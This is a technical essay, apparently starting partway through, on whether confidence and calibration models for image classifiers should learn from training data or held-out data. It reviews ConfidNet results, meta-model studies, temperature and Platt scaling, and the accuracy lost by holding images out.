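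But the number of errors doesn't explain how far each score fell. The small MNIST network had fewer held-out errors than the MLP, 58 against 123, yet its score fell by less than half as much. SVHN had a larger imbalance between the two sources than either MNIST classifier, yet its score fell by under three points. In all three settings, the held-out version ended up at or below MCP. The MLP's score fell the most because its training-set version had the biggest lead over MCP, nearly 20 points, while on SVHN the lead was only 2.5 points. With 250 errors or fewer, ConfidNet plausibly learned nothing useful beyond what MCP already provides.

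That wouldn't be surprising for a network of this size. In the SVHN experiments, ConfidNet's inner layers had 400 units each. The connections between them alone had about 480,000 weights, and the held-out set contained roughly 250 errors to train them on.

A 10% held-out set was also unlikely to contain more errors than the training set. It has a ninth as many images as the remaining 90%, so it contains more errors only if the classifier's error rate on it is more than nine times as high. Among the five image classifiers, the ratio came close to nine only on CIFAR-100, where it was 7.4. If the error rates stayed the same, the held-out set would have to be about 12% of the data on CIFAR-100 and 45% for the MNIST MLP to contain as many errors as the training set.

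### What the easy datasets can and cannot show

Held-out data did worst with the classifiers that had overfitted least. Both MNIST classifiers and the SVHN classifier had almost the same error rate on training and held-out images. Two of them had a slightly lower rate on the held-out images, possibly because the researchers measured training accuracy while random alterations to the images or the network were switched on. These classifiers' errors on training images were probably much like their errors on new images, and there were many more of them than held-out errors. An engineer who compared the two accuracies beforehand would have chosen the training set.

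CIFAR-100 is a better test of whether realistic errors help, because the classifier failed much more often on held-out images than on training images. The held-out version of the confidence model did just as well as the training-set version, although it learned from 5,000 images instead of 45,000 and had about 350 fewer classifier errors to learn from. Each held-out image was therefore considerably more useful than each training image, even though using held-out images brought no measurable improvement overall.

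The CIFAR-100 result also counts against the strongest objection to using training data. ConfidNet was trained on a classifier that was right on more than 95% of its training images, and it still beat MCP on new images. A confidence model can therefore learn something useful about ranking from in-sample errors, even though the classifier's error rate is lower on training images than on new ones.

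However, none of the six classifiers had fitted its training data completely. The lowest training error rate was 1.06%, which left 572 errors. The results therefore don't show what happens when a classifier fits its training data completely, which is the case that worried one of the reviewers and the one where using the training set is expected to fail.

Corbière and colleagues overstate their findings on their conference poster, writing that a held-out set improves ConfidNet only when accuracy is low and the dataset is large. The only improvement was on CIFAR-100, and it was within noise. In the paper, they suggest more cautiously that held-out data could help when the classifier's accuracy is low or middling.

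### Did both versions get the same training?

The second phase of ConfidNet's training, called fine-tuning, is optional. The 2020 appendix of Corbière and colleagues gives the training-set version's scores with and without it. Next to the scores in the 2019 comparison, they reveal an inconsistency:

| AUPR-Error (%) | Training set, no fine-tuning | Training set, fine-tuned | Training-set score in the comparison | Held-out score in the comparison |
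|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 57.34 | 57.37 | 57.34 | 33.41 |
| MNIST, small network | 43.94 | 45.89 | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN | 50.43 | 50.72 | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.44 | 49.94 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid | 50.12 | 50.51 | 50.28 | 50.15 |

The training-set scores for MNIST come from ConfidNet without fine-tuning, and those for SVHN and both CIFAR datasets come from the fine-tuned ConfidNet. The CamVid score matches neither. The researchers don't state whether they fine-tuned the version trained on held-out data.

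Whether the held-out version was fine-tuned doesn't matter for the MNIST results, where the gaps are much larger than the effect of fine-tuning. It could reverse the CIFAR-10 result, because fine-tuning improved the score there by 3.5 points, more than three times the training set's lead. If the held-out version was not fine-tuned, the fair comparison is 48.93 against 46.44, which puts held-out data ahead by 2.5 points.

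On CIFAR-100, the version trained on held-out data would score 1.2 points higher instead of 0.17. In the five-run results in Corbière's thesis, fine-tuning helps even more on CIFAR-100, raising the training-set version's score from 71.30 to 73.55. The thesis also doesn't state whether the held-out version was fine-tuned.

The two versions may also have differed in ways that put the held-out version at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of its errors. The researchers trained ConfidNet for 100 passes through its data and kept the weights with the best AUPR-Error on the validation set. That was a fair check for the training-set version, which hadn't learned from the validation images, but the held-out version was trained on them. Unless the researchers set aside another portion, they would have kept the weights from the point where it had best memorised its own examples. The held-out version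 would also have had about a ninth as many weight updates if the batches were the same size, because it was trained on 10% of the data rather than 90%.

### The missing experiments

The comparison changed three things at once: whether the classifier had learned from the images, how many images there were, and how many errors they contained. A cleaner experiment would also train ConfidNet on 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 training images, which would contain about 220 errors, against about 1,650 in the held-out set of the same size. If the held-out version performed better, the researchers could randomly remove held-out errors until both sets had 220, then check whether it still did. Any remaining advantage would come from the held-out errors being more realistic.

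The result is also limited because the researchers tried only one size of held-out set and trained both versions to predict TCP. A reviewer had expected held-out data to help most with right/wrong labels, which is reasonable because those labels carry less information than TCP, so a model trained on them depends more on having plenty of errors to learn from.

The comparison also reports only AUPR-Error, which depends on how the confidence values rank the predictions. The researchers measured ConfidNet's ECE elsewhere, but did not compare the two versions on it. The held-out version could therefore have had much more accurate confidence values on CIFAR-100 without a higher AUPR-Error.

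The reviewers of Corbière and colleagues' paper accepted the comparison as an answer to their question. Two raised their scores, and all three voted to accept it for publication. One still asked for a note that there might be better ways to use the validation set without making the classifier less accurate. Another recommended concentrating on large datasets, where the first results looked more interesting.

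### Later tests of ConfidNet and its successors

Direct comparisons since then are scarce. Researchers have tested ConfidNet again several times, but mostly by comparing a single version of it with other confidence scores. These tests can show whether its advantage over MCP holds in other settings, but not which data it should be trained on.

The advantage has not been consistent. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, when the test images came from the same source as the training images, ConfidNet ranked third among the methods on SVHN and on a collection of tissue images, fourth on CIFAR-10, and twelfth on photographs from wildlife cameras.

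*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) tested ConfidNet on tables of measurements instead of images, and MCP often did better. On a dataset of 12,960 records about nursery school applications, MCP scored 0.448 and ConfidNet 0.035. ConfidNet also scored lower on a dataset of about 130,000 records, 0.299 against MCP's 0.361, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation.

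These results make the 2019 comparison harder to generalise. Corbière and colleagues found that ConfidNet beat MCP in all six settings when it learned from the training set, but other researchers found settings where it did not. A different source of marks might have helped in those settings, or the problem might lie in ConfidNet's design or tuning. Finding out would require training ConfidNet once on the training set and once on held-out data, with the same classifier.

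*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer confidence model for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The confidence model receives numerical representations of the image and the descriptions. It is trained on labels marking each classification as right or wrong, with a loss that weights the two differently. *ViLU* reports significant gains over earlier failure predictors on a range of datasets, but comparing different methods doesn't separate the effect of the training data from that of the design.

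An engineer can often use a vision-language model without training it further on the images to be classified. If those images and their labels played no part in its original training, all its predictions on them are out-of-sample, including those on the dataset's designated training set. The confidence model can then learn from all of these predictions without taking any examples away from the classifier. If the engineer trains the vision-language model on the same images to make it more accurate, the original problem returns.

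## What does holding data out cost, and how much is enough?

The ConfidNet comparison didn't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when an engineer holds images back. Holding back only a few keeps that loss small, but then the confidence model has few errors to learn from:

errors available = size of the held-out set × the classifier's error rate on new images.

A classifier that gets 8% of new images wrong makes about 400 errors on a held-out set of 5,000 images, but one that gets 1% wrong makes only about 50. Getting 400 errors from the second classifier would take about 40,000 images, so more accurate classifiers need larger held-out sets.

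### What the classifier loses

A learning curve shows how a classifier's error rate falls as its training set grows. Once the training set is large enough, the curve often follows a power law:

error rate = c × n^(−β),

where n is the number of training examples, c is a constant and β sets how quickly the error falls. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports a β of 0.309 for the error rate of ResNets on image classification. At that value, doubling the training set removes about 19% of the errors. Taking away a small share of the training set raises the error rate by roughly 0.31 times that share, so a classifier with 10% fewer images makes about 3% more errors.

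The exponent varies between tasks. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports 0.62, which means that losing training data raises the error about twice as much. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) also found that curves fit better with an added constant for errors that no amount of data would remove. An engineer can roughly estimate the local slope by training the classifier on, say, 60% and 80% of the images and comparing the error rates.

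### Dividing 50,000 images

Suppose a classifier trained on all 50,000 images would get 7.5% of new images wrong, and its learning curve has an exponent of 0.309. People will check the least confident tenth of its answers. Suppose also that MCP would put half of the errors in that tenth, however the engineer splits the data. Out of 10,000 new answers, 750 would be wrong, and 375 of those would go unchecked.

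If the engineer holds images back, the classifier makes more errors, and the confidence model has to catch a larger share of them just to keep the number that slip through at 375:

| Held out | Classifier's error rate | Errors in the held-out set | Share of errors the confidence model must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.50% | 0 | 50.0% (MCP) |
| 1,000 | 7.55% | 75 | 50.3% |
| 5,000 | 7.75% | 387 | 51.6% |
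| 10,000 | 8.03% | 803 | 53.3% |
| 20,000 | 8.78% | 1,756 | 57.3% |

Holding out 5,000 images is worthwhile here if the confidence model is slightly better than MCP, catching 52% of the errors where MCP would catch 50%. Holding out 20,000 is worthwhile only if the confidence model is much better than MCP, and such models are rare. With the plant images' exponent of 0.62, the share of errors the confidence model must catch rises to 53.2% for 5,000 images and 63.6% for 20,000.

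The table doesn't show whether 387 errors are enough to reach 52%. That depends on the confidence model.

### A split that cost accuracy

Chen and colleagues held out a large share of the CIFAR-10 training images, leaving 30,000 of the 50,000 to train their classifier. It was right on 90.4% of test images. They cite 92.5% for the same network trained on all 50,000, so holding out data led to about 210 more errors per 10,000 answers. The two accuracies imply an exponent of about 0.48, between the two published values above, although they come from separate training runs.

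The researchers tried two kinds of meta-model. One was logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with learned weights and turns the sum into a probability. The other was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Each came in a blackbox version and in a whitebox version with 17 probes. The probes also learned from the meta-model's 10,000 images. These are the AUROCs on test images:

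| | Clean labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Blackbox, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Blackbox, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Whitebox, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Whitebox, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.88 |

On clean labels, the held-out images did not improve ranking. One of the whitebox models did worse than MCP, for reasons the researchers couldn't find. An engineer with clean labels would have done better to train the classifier on all 50,000 images and use MCP.

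With random wrong labels on 30% of the images, the classifier's accuracy on the clean test set fell to 77.4%, and the meta-models did much better than MCP. At a threshold that accepts 70% of the right answers, 95% of the accepted answers are right with the whitebox boosted trees, compared with 87% with MCP.

This is surprising at first, because the meta-model's own marks were unreliable too. By the percentages above, about half of its "wrong" marks belonged to answers that were actually right. But random label errors don't disturb the ranking much. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the probability that it gets the mark "right" is

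0.7 × p + (0.3/9) × (1 − p) = 0.033 + 0.667 × p.

The second term covers wrong answers that happen to match a label chosen at random from the nine wrong ones. The result rises with p, so a meta-model that learns it perfectly ranks answers correctly, but its confidence values would be far too low, with a maximum of 0.70.

The gain over MCP has at least two sources. The blackbox trees, which had no access to the inner layers, raised AUROC from MCP's 0.74 to 0.80, and adding the probes raised it to 0.88. Chen and colleagues found that the whitebox trees made little use of the final layer, which is directly exposed to the wrong labels, and used earlier layers instead.

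These results don't show that held-out data was better than training data, because the researchers didn't train any meta-model on the classifier's 30,000 images. A meta-model trained on those images might have done badly when some labels were wrong, because the classifier's answer counts as right wherever it has memorised a wrong label. But the classifier's inner layers might have helped that meta-model too.

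### How many errors are enough?

The simplest confidence model gives every answer the same confidence, so it has only one number to estimate. If the held-out set contains m errors and many more right answers, the estimated odds of being right have a relative uncertainty of roughly 1/√m. With 100 errors that is about 10%, so if the estimated confidence is 0.90, the true value could easily be 0.89 or 0.91. With 10 errors it is about 32%, and the range is 0.87 to 0.93.

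A confidence model that learns a separate number for each of ten groups of images needs 100 errors in each group, or 1,000 in total, for the same precision. At an error rate of 7.7%, that takes about 13,000 images instead of 1,300.

Calibrators, small models that use held-out data to correct a classifier's probabilities, show this effect well because researchers have tested versions with anything from one parameter to thousands. With K classes, temperature scaling has one parameter, vector scaling has 2K and matrix scaling has K(K + 1). Vector and matrix scaling therefore have 20 and 110 parameters on CIFAR-10, and 200 and 10,100 on CIFAR-100.

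*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) compared temperature scaling with matrix scaling on five CIFAR-10 networks and five CIFAR-100 networks. It measured log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class), where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave similar improvements for four of the five networks, and matrix scaling did better on the fifth. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.13 to 0.96, while matrix scaling raised it by 8 to 38. A log loss that high means the calibrator often gave the correct class almost no probability.

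The researchers then added penalties that pull matrix scaling towards temperature scaling, more strongly when there are fewer held-out examples. This version still had more than 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-100, yet it did slightly better than temperature scaling on four of the networks and clearly better on the fifth. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how much held-out data a model needs. A flexible model can learn from a small held-out set if it is kept simple until there is enough data to support more complexity.

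*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark with nearly 2,000 experiments, had similar results. Penalised matrix scaling came first on average when there were more than two classes. Ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. General-purpose boosted trees, the same kind of model as Chen and colleagues' best meta-model, usually did worse than methods designed for calibration. One boosted-tree model improved when the researchers kept its trees small and forced its output to rise with the classifier's original probability.

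With very small held-out sets, even a model with one input can overfit. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, calibrated models that predict credit risk on nine datasets, using 20% of each for calibration. On two small datasets, where the calibration sets had 200 and 264 examples and the models were already well calibrated, calibration made ECE worse. Each of those sets would have had only about 60 examples of the rarer outcome. Cavus mainly blames isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function of any shape and can add a step to match a few chance results. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, seemed safer. This explanation is a conjecture, and Cavus does not say how large a calibration set has to be.

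According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), Platt originally fitted Platt scaling on the training set in 1999 and softened the labels to compensate.

A few dozen images can be enough for segmentation, because each image supplies many labelled pixels. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) varied the calibration set from 5 to 99 street scenes and found stable results at around 50. With the smallest sets, the more flexible calibrators could get worse.

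Calibrators only adjust the classifier's probabilities. A deep confidence model such as ConfidNet must also learn which features matter, so it should need more errors. In the comparison by Corbière and colleagues, the held-out version of ConfidNet did not beat MCP with roughly 60 to 250 errors but did with about 1,650, though that was on a different dataset, so these numbers are only a loose guide. In the 50,000-image example, collecting 1,650 errors would take a held-out set of about 19,000 images and raise the classifier's error rate from 7.5% to 8.7%. A small or strongly penalised confidence model might need only a few hundred errors, which 5,000 held-out images would provide.

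Some methods don't need a separate calibration set. Out-of-fold predictions require training several classifiers instead. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) trains the calibrator together with the network, which isn't possible once the classifier is frozen.

### Using one held-out set for several jobs

Engineers often use the same held-out images to decide when to stop training the classifier, choose its settings and fit the confidence model. The harm depends on which choices they make with the images.

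Choosing the classifier this way biases the confidence model fairly little. Suppose an engineer picks the best of 20 versions on 5,000 held-out images, and each version has a true error rate of 7.7%. On average, luck lowers the winner's measured error rate by at most about 0.7 percentage points. A confidence model fitted on the same images would then put the odds of being correct about 11% too high, so a confidence of 0.90 should be 0.89. By contrast, fitting a confidence model on the training set of Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki's ResNet-18 would have made the odds about three times too high. Luck also has less effect when the versions were saved at different points in one training run, because they make many of the same errors.

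Fitting a single parameter on the same images also seems safe. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) held out 10% of the training images and used them to choose when to stop training and also to fit temperature scaling. Their ResNet-18 had a test ECE of about 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on CIFAR-100.

They chose the stopping point by the log loss after temperature scaling, so they had to fit a temperature for every candidate stopping point. On tabular data, they tested whether it was better to fit the temperature on one part of the held-out set and measure the loss on another. Using the whole set for both worked equally well. They suggest this may be because temperature scaling has only one parameter, and they warn that more flexible calibrators are more likely to overfit. The advantage of their stopping rule over the usual one became clear only with about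 1,600 or more held-out examples.

It is dangerous to decide when to stop training a flexible confidence model by its score on the images it is learning from. That score keeps improving as the model memorises the images, so it doesn't reveal the overfitting. The engineer can instead split the held-out set again. With 5,000 images and 387 errors, the confidence model might learn from 4,000 images with about 310 errors, which leaves about 77 errors for deciding when to stop. Cross-validation allows the final confidence model to learn from all 387 errors. The engineer divides the held-out set into five parts, trains on four and measures on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement. The average result shows how long to train the final model on the whole set.

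The same issue arises in conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers and uses held-out data to guarantee how often the set contains the right one. *SpeedCP* (2025) compared tuning and calibrating on the same data with splitting the data in half. The results were similar, but with reuse the sets contained the right answer slightly more often than intended. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) shows that reusing data over several rounds of selection may cause no visible problem on well-behaved data, even though the formal guarantee no longer holds.

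### Learning from training data, stopping on validation data

Deciding when to stop training is much simpler than learning thousands of weights, so it should need fewer examples of the classifier's errors. One compromise is therefore to train the confidence model on the classifier's training set and use validation data only to decide when to stop. Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*.

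Their meta-model reads features from several layers of the frozen classifier and outputs a positive number α_c for each class c. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The meta-model's own probability for class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the α's. The larger the sum, the more concentrated the distribution is around those probabilities.

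The meta-model learns from the class labels and doesn't need labels for whether the classifier was right. Training rewards it for giving the correct class a high probability and penalises it for moving too far from a uniform distribution. It can therefore learn something even from a training set on which the classifier made no errors, although the features may still differ on new images.

Shen and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training data for validation. Training usually stops when the validation loss starts to rise, but they found this worked poorly for uncertainty, possibly because the model was already overconfident by then. They instead stopped when the meta-model was best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

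They compared it with MCP and with the whitebox meta-model of Chen and colleagues, which learned from a separate validation set. These are averages over five runs, with the highest class probability as the Dirichlet meta-model's confidence score:

| | MCP | Whitebox | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (%), MNIST | 96.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| AUROC (%), CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| AUROC (%), CIFAR-100 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 85.8 |
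| AUPR-Error (%), MNIST | 39.4 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| AUPR-Error (%), CIFAR-10 | 46.6 | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| AUPR-Error (%), CIFAR-100 | 65.7 | 52.5 | 68.2 |

The Dirichlet meta-model beat the whitebox meta-model in every comparison, but the two differ in design as well as in training data. Compared with MCP, its AUPR-Error was higher on all three datasets, but its AUROC was about the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a point lower on CIFAR-100.

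The AUPR-Error gains are hard to interpret because the methods were scored on different predictions. MCP was scored on detecting the classifier's errors, and the Dirichlet meta-model was scored on detecting errors in its own predictions. If the meta-model made more errors than the classifier, that alone would tend to raise its AUPR-Error, and Shen and colleagues don't report its accuracy in this experiment. An engineer who wants to keep the original classifier's answers can't tell from these figures how well the meta-model would detect errors in them.

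The compromise's drawback is also unclear, because the paper doesn't state whether the classifier had trained on the 20% used for validation. If it had, the stopping point depended on features the classifier had already fitted. If it hadn't, the classifier had a fifth less training data, which at an exponent of 0.309 means about 7% more errors. A smaller validation set would probably have been enough, since it was only used to choose a stopping point within at most 50 passes through the data.

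## Does the answer differ for calibration and for failure detection?

The answer can differ. A confidence model trained on the classifier's training data may rank new answers well by how likely they are to be right, which is enough for failure detection, but still overestimate those probabilities, which makes it poorly calibrated.

On CIFAR-100, for example, ConfidNet ranked new answers about equally well whether it learned from the training set or from held-out images. But its calibration was poor when it learned from the training set, which is its default. Corbière and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.61%, compared with 22.37% for MCP. The classifier was right on about 66% of new images, so if the scores were too high at every level, average confidence was about 0.82 for ConfidNet and 0.88 for MCP. The ResNet-18 in *Rethinking Early Stopping* had an ECE of about 1.6% on CIFAR-100 after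 temperature scaling on held-out images, though that was a different classifier.

Part of ConfidNet's ECE may come from its target instead of its data, because TCP is not the probability that an answer is right. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives them 0.60 and 0.40, and 60% of such answers are right. TCP is 0.60 for the right answers and 0.40 for the wrong ones, so its average is

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.52.

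Even with unlimited held-out data, ConfidNet would learn to output 0.52 for answers that are right 60% of the time. Scores from a model trained on TCP therefore have to be recalibrated if they need to be calibrated, whichever data the model was trained on.

### Fitting a temperature on training data

Temperature scaling has only one number to fit, which makes it easy to see what goes wrong with training data. The classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number T before converting them into probabilities:

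p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The engineer chooses the T with the lowest log loss. For an image whose correct class is y, the log loss is

−log(p_y) = log(1 + Σ e^(−(z_y − z_k)/T)), summed over the other classes k.

If the classifier is right about the image, z_y is larger than every other score, so every exponent is negative. Lowering T makes the exponents more negative, and the loss falls towards zero. If the classifier is right about every training image, the average loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, and no T minimizes it. A program searching for the best T would stop at its iteration limit or at the lowest value it allows, with nearly every confidence close to 1.

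When the classifier is wrong, however, some other class has a higher score than y, so its exponent is positive. As T goes to zero, the loss on that image grows without limit, roughly in proportion to 1/T. A held-out set with errors in it therefore has its lowest loss at some T above zero.

Suppose there are two classes, and the chosen class always leads the other by 4 points. The classifier is right on all of its training images and on 80% of held-out images:

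| T | Confidence | Log loss, training | Log loss, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.513 |
| 2.89 | 0.80 | 0.224 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.600 |
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 | 3.200 |

The held-out loss is lowest at T = 2.89, where the confidence matches the 80% accuracy. The training loss falls with each row of the table. The original classifier (T = 1) was already overconfident, and fitting T on its training images makes it even more overconfident.

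With a few training errors, T would stop falling, but it would still be too low. If the classifier were right on 99.8% of training images, again with a lead of 4 points every time, the training loss would be lowest at T = 0.64, where the confidence is 0.998. In this simple case, the fitted confidence matches the classifier's accuracy on whatever data the engineer uses for the fit.

### From Platt scaling to current practice

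The problem is older than deep learning. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, Platt (1999) converted the scores of a support vector machine into probabilities. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that keeps as far as possible from the nearest examples. Its output is a score f, and the sign of f gives the class. Platt scaling turns the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that has two parameters, A and B:

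P(positive class | f) = 1 / (1 + e^(A×f + B)).

University lecture slides on Platt's paper explain why the classifier's scores on its training data are bad for fitting A and B. Training gives the examples at the margin a score of exactly 1, which new examples are unlikely to have. The curve would therefore be fitted to a different distribution of scores from the one it is later used on. The slides' remedies include holding out 30% of the data and cross-validation.

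Platt's softened labels, which *The Well-Tempered Classifier* describes as compensation for fitting on the training set, also have a use with held-out data. According to Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, they prevent the curve from overfitting the examples it learns from. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the targets are

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1, and 1/(N₋ + 2) instead of 0.

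With 2,000 examples of each class, the softened targets are 0.9995 and 0.0005. If the classifier separates its training examples perfectly, softening keeps the curve from becoming infinitely steep, but the confidence is still about 0.9995, which is too high if the classifier gets 10% of new examples wrong.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that, without softening, the fitted curve becomes a step that outputs only 0 or 1 if the classifier scores every positive training example above every negative one. This is the two-parameter version of T going to zero. They concluded that calibration needs an independent set, and in their experiments trained each classifier on 4,000 examples and calibrated it on another 1,000. They didn't consider the separate set a drawback, because the same 1,000 examples can also be used to choose between models and settings.

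The neural networks in that study were already well calibrated, and the researchers found that scaling might make their calibration slightly worse. Deeper networks developed later were often poorly calibrated, but Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, was surprisingly effective at correcting this.

The advice to use independent data is now standard. The scikit-learn guide warns that a calibrator fitted on training outputs will give probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should be. The library can also calibrate a classifier that is already trained and frozen, but the engineer then has to make sure that the training and calibration data don't overlap.

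*CalArena*, by Berta and colleagues, includes held-out data in its definition of post-hoc calibration. All of its experiments fit the calibrator on validation predictions and evaluate it on test predictions. Because the benchmark never fits a calibrator on training data, it provides no evidence that held-out data works better. The case for held-out data rests on the arguments above and on the overconfidence that researchers have measured in networks that fit their training sets.

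*CalArena* is more useful for choosing a calibrator. Its two-class results are the closest match because a confidence model predicts one of two outcomes, right or wrong, although they concern class probabilities rather than a second model's scores. Berta and colleagues found that the three best methods on average, including Platt scaling on log-odds, all fit smooth curves to the logarithms of the probabilities. Applying Platt scaling directly to the probabilities, as scikit-learn does, worsened the predictions of classical models for tabular data.

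How much calibration helps also varies with the type of model. Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others on the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For classical two-class models on tabular data, the best calibrators won about 60% of these comparisons, and uncalibrated probabilities won about 50%. For two-class image models, uncalibrated probabilities won less than 20%.

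### Ranking first, calibration second

Failure detection and calibration don't have to use the same data. An engineer can train the confidence model on the classifier's training set, where examples are plentiful, and then recalibrate its scores on a small held-out set. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) similarly describes probability models as having two parts, a function that scores each example and a "link function" that turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

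Whether this works depends on how P_train(right | f) and P_new(right | f) are related, where f is again what the confidence model receives about an image. Suppose that

P_new(right | f) = φ(P_train(right | f))

for some function φ that always rises. The training set then gives the correct order, and only φ is missing. A held-out set can supply φ with far fewer errors than a confidence model would need to learn the order from scratch, because φ has one input and the confidence model may have hundreds.

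The simplest φ corrects only for the change in the classifier's success rate. Taking logarithms turns the odds formula from Bayes' rule into a sum. For a confidence score s and a success rate π,

log-odds of being right = log[P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + log[π / (1 − π)].

If the first term is the same for training images and new ones, the correction only has to replace the second:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log[π_new / (1 − π_new)] − log[π_train / (1 − π_train)].

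For the CIFAR-100 classifier of Corbière and colleagues, the log-odds of being right are 3.07 on training images (95.56%) and 0.66 on validation images (65.96%), so the correction subtracts 2.41 from every log-odds. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Subtracting 2.41 leaves about 0.54, which is a confidence of about 0.63. A confidence model that learned from right/wrong marks on these training images would need the following corrections:

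| Confidence learned from training images | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 |

A small held-out set measures the new success rate well enough. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 66%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Changing the accuracy by that much in either direction keeps the corrected value for a confidence of 0.95 between 0.62 and 0.65.

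But the shift relies on a strong assumption. Right answers must have the same distribution of scores on training images as on new ones, and so must wrong answers. There are at least three ways for this to fail:

- The classifier has memorised difficult images. They count as right answers in the training set and tend to have high scores there. New images of the same kind get lower scores even when the answer is right.
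- The training errors are mostly mislabelled images, whose scores may look nothing like those of ordinary errors.
- The classifier makes no training errors. The training odds are then infinite, and the formula has no answer.

The earlier example with easy and hard inputs slightly violates the assumption, so the shift nearly corrected the confidence for hard inputs but not for easy ones.

An engineer can check the assumption by plotting the scores of right answers on training images and on held-out images, then doing the same for wrong answers. If the plots disagree, a slope a may help:

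new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

This is Platt scaling applied to the confidence model's log-odds. When a is below 1, it shrinks the differences between answers that training data exaggerated. The answers stay in the same order as long as a is positive.

In the running example, holding out 1,000 of the 50,000 images for this second stage would barely affect the classifier's accuracy and would provide about 75 errors, enough to estimate b with an uncertainty of about 12% in the odds. Estimating a as well would add some uncertainty. Training a deep confidence model on 75 errors would be much less promising, judging by ConfidNet's results on MNIST.

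Corbière and colleagues' comparison didn't include a ConfidNet trained on the training set and recalibrated on held-out images. On CIFAR-100, recalibration with a and b would have left the training-set version's AUPR-Error unchanged and should have lowered its ECE by an unknown amount.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration can't make up for a bad ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. They compare the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of a perfect ordering, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy A that accepts a share c of its answers, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of

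1 if c ≤ A, and A/c if c > A.

In the first section's table of ten images, the classifier's accuracy A is 0.7. Of the seven most confident answers, for images A to G, six are right and one is wrong, an accuracy of 86%. A perfect ordering would reach 100%, so the gap is 14 percentage points.

Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function φ keeps the answers in the same order. An answer's confidence s is at least the old threshold τ exactly when φ(s) is at least φ(τ). The seven most confident answers are still A to G, and the gap is still 14 points. The accepted answers and the gap are also unchanged at every other share c, so this recalibration can't improve the trade-off between how many answers the system accepts and how many of those are right.

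Calibration can change how many answers the system accepts if the threshold is fixed. With a threshold of 0.90, the CIFAR-100 correction above would reject an answer with an original confidence of 0.95, because its corrected confidence is only 0.63. A hospital that refers every case below 0.90 to a doctor would then refer many more cases. But raising the threshold to 0.99 on the original scores would have the same effect.

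Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two classes, because it uses the scores of all the classes. Suppose image X has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes, and image Y has 0.62 for one class and 0.01 for each of 38 others. MCP ranks Y slightly above X. At a temperature of 2, X's confidence is 0.55 and Y's is 0.17, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot note that such changes have produced small gains in ranking, but argue that they are inherently limited.

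Their experiments on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 are consistent with this. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three but left the gap to the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the answers.

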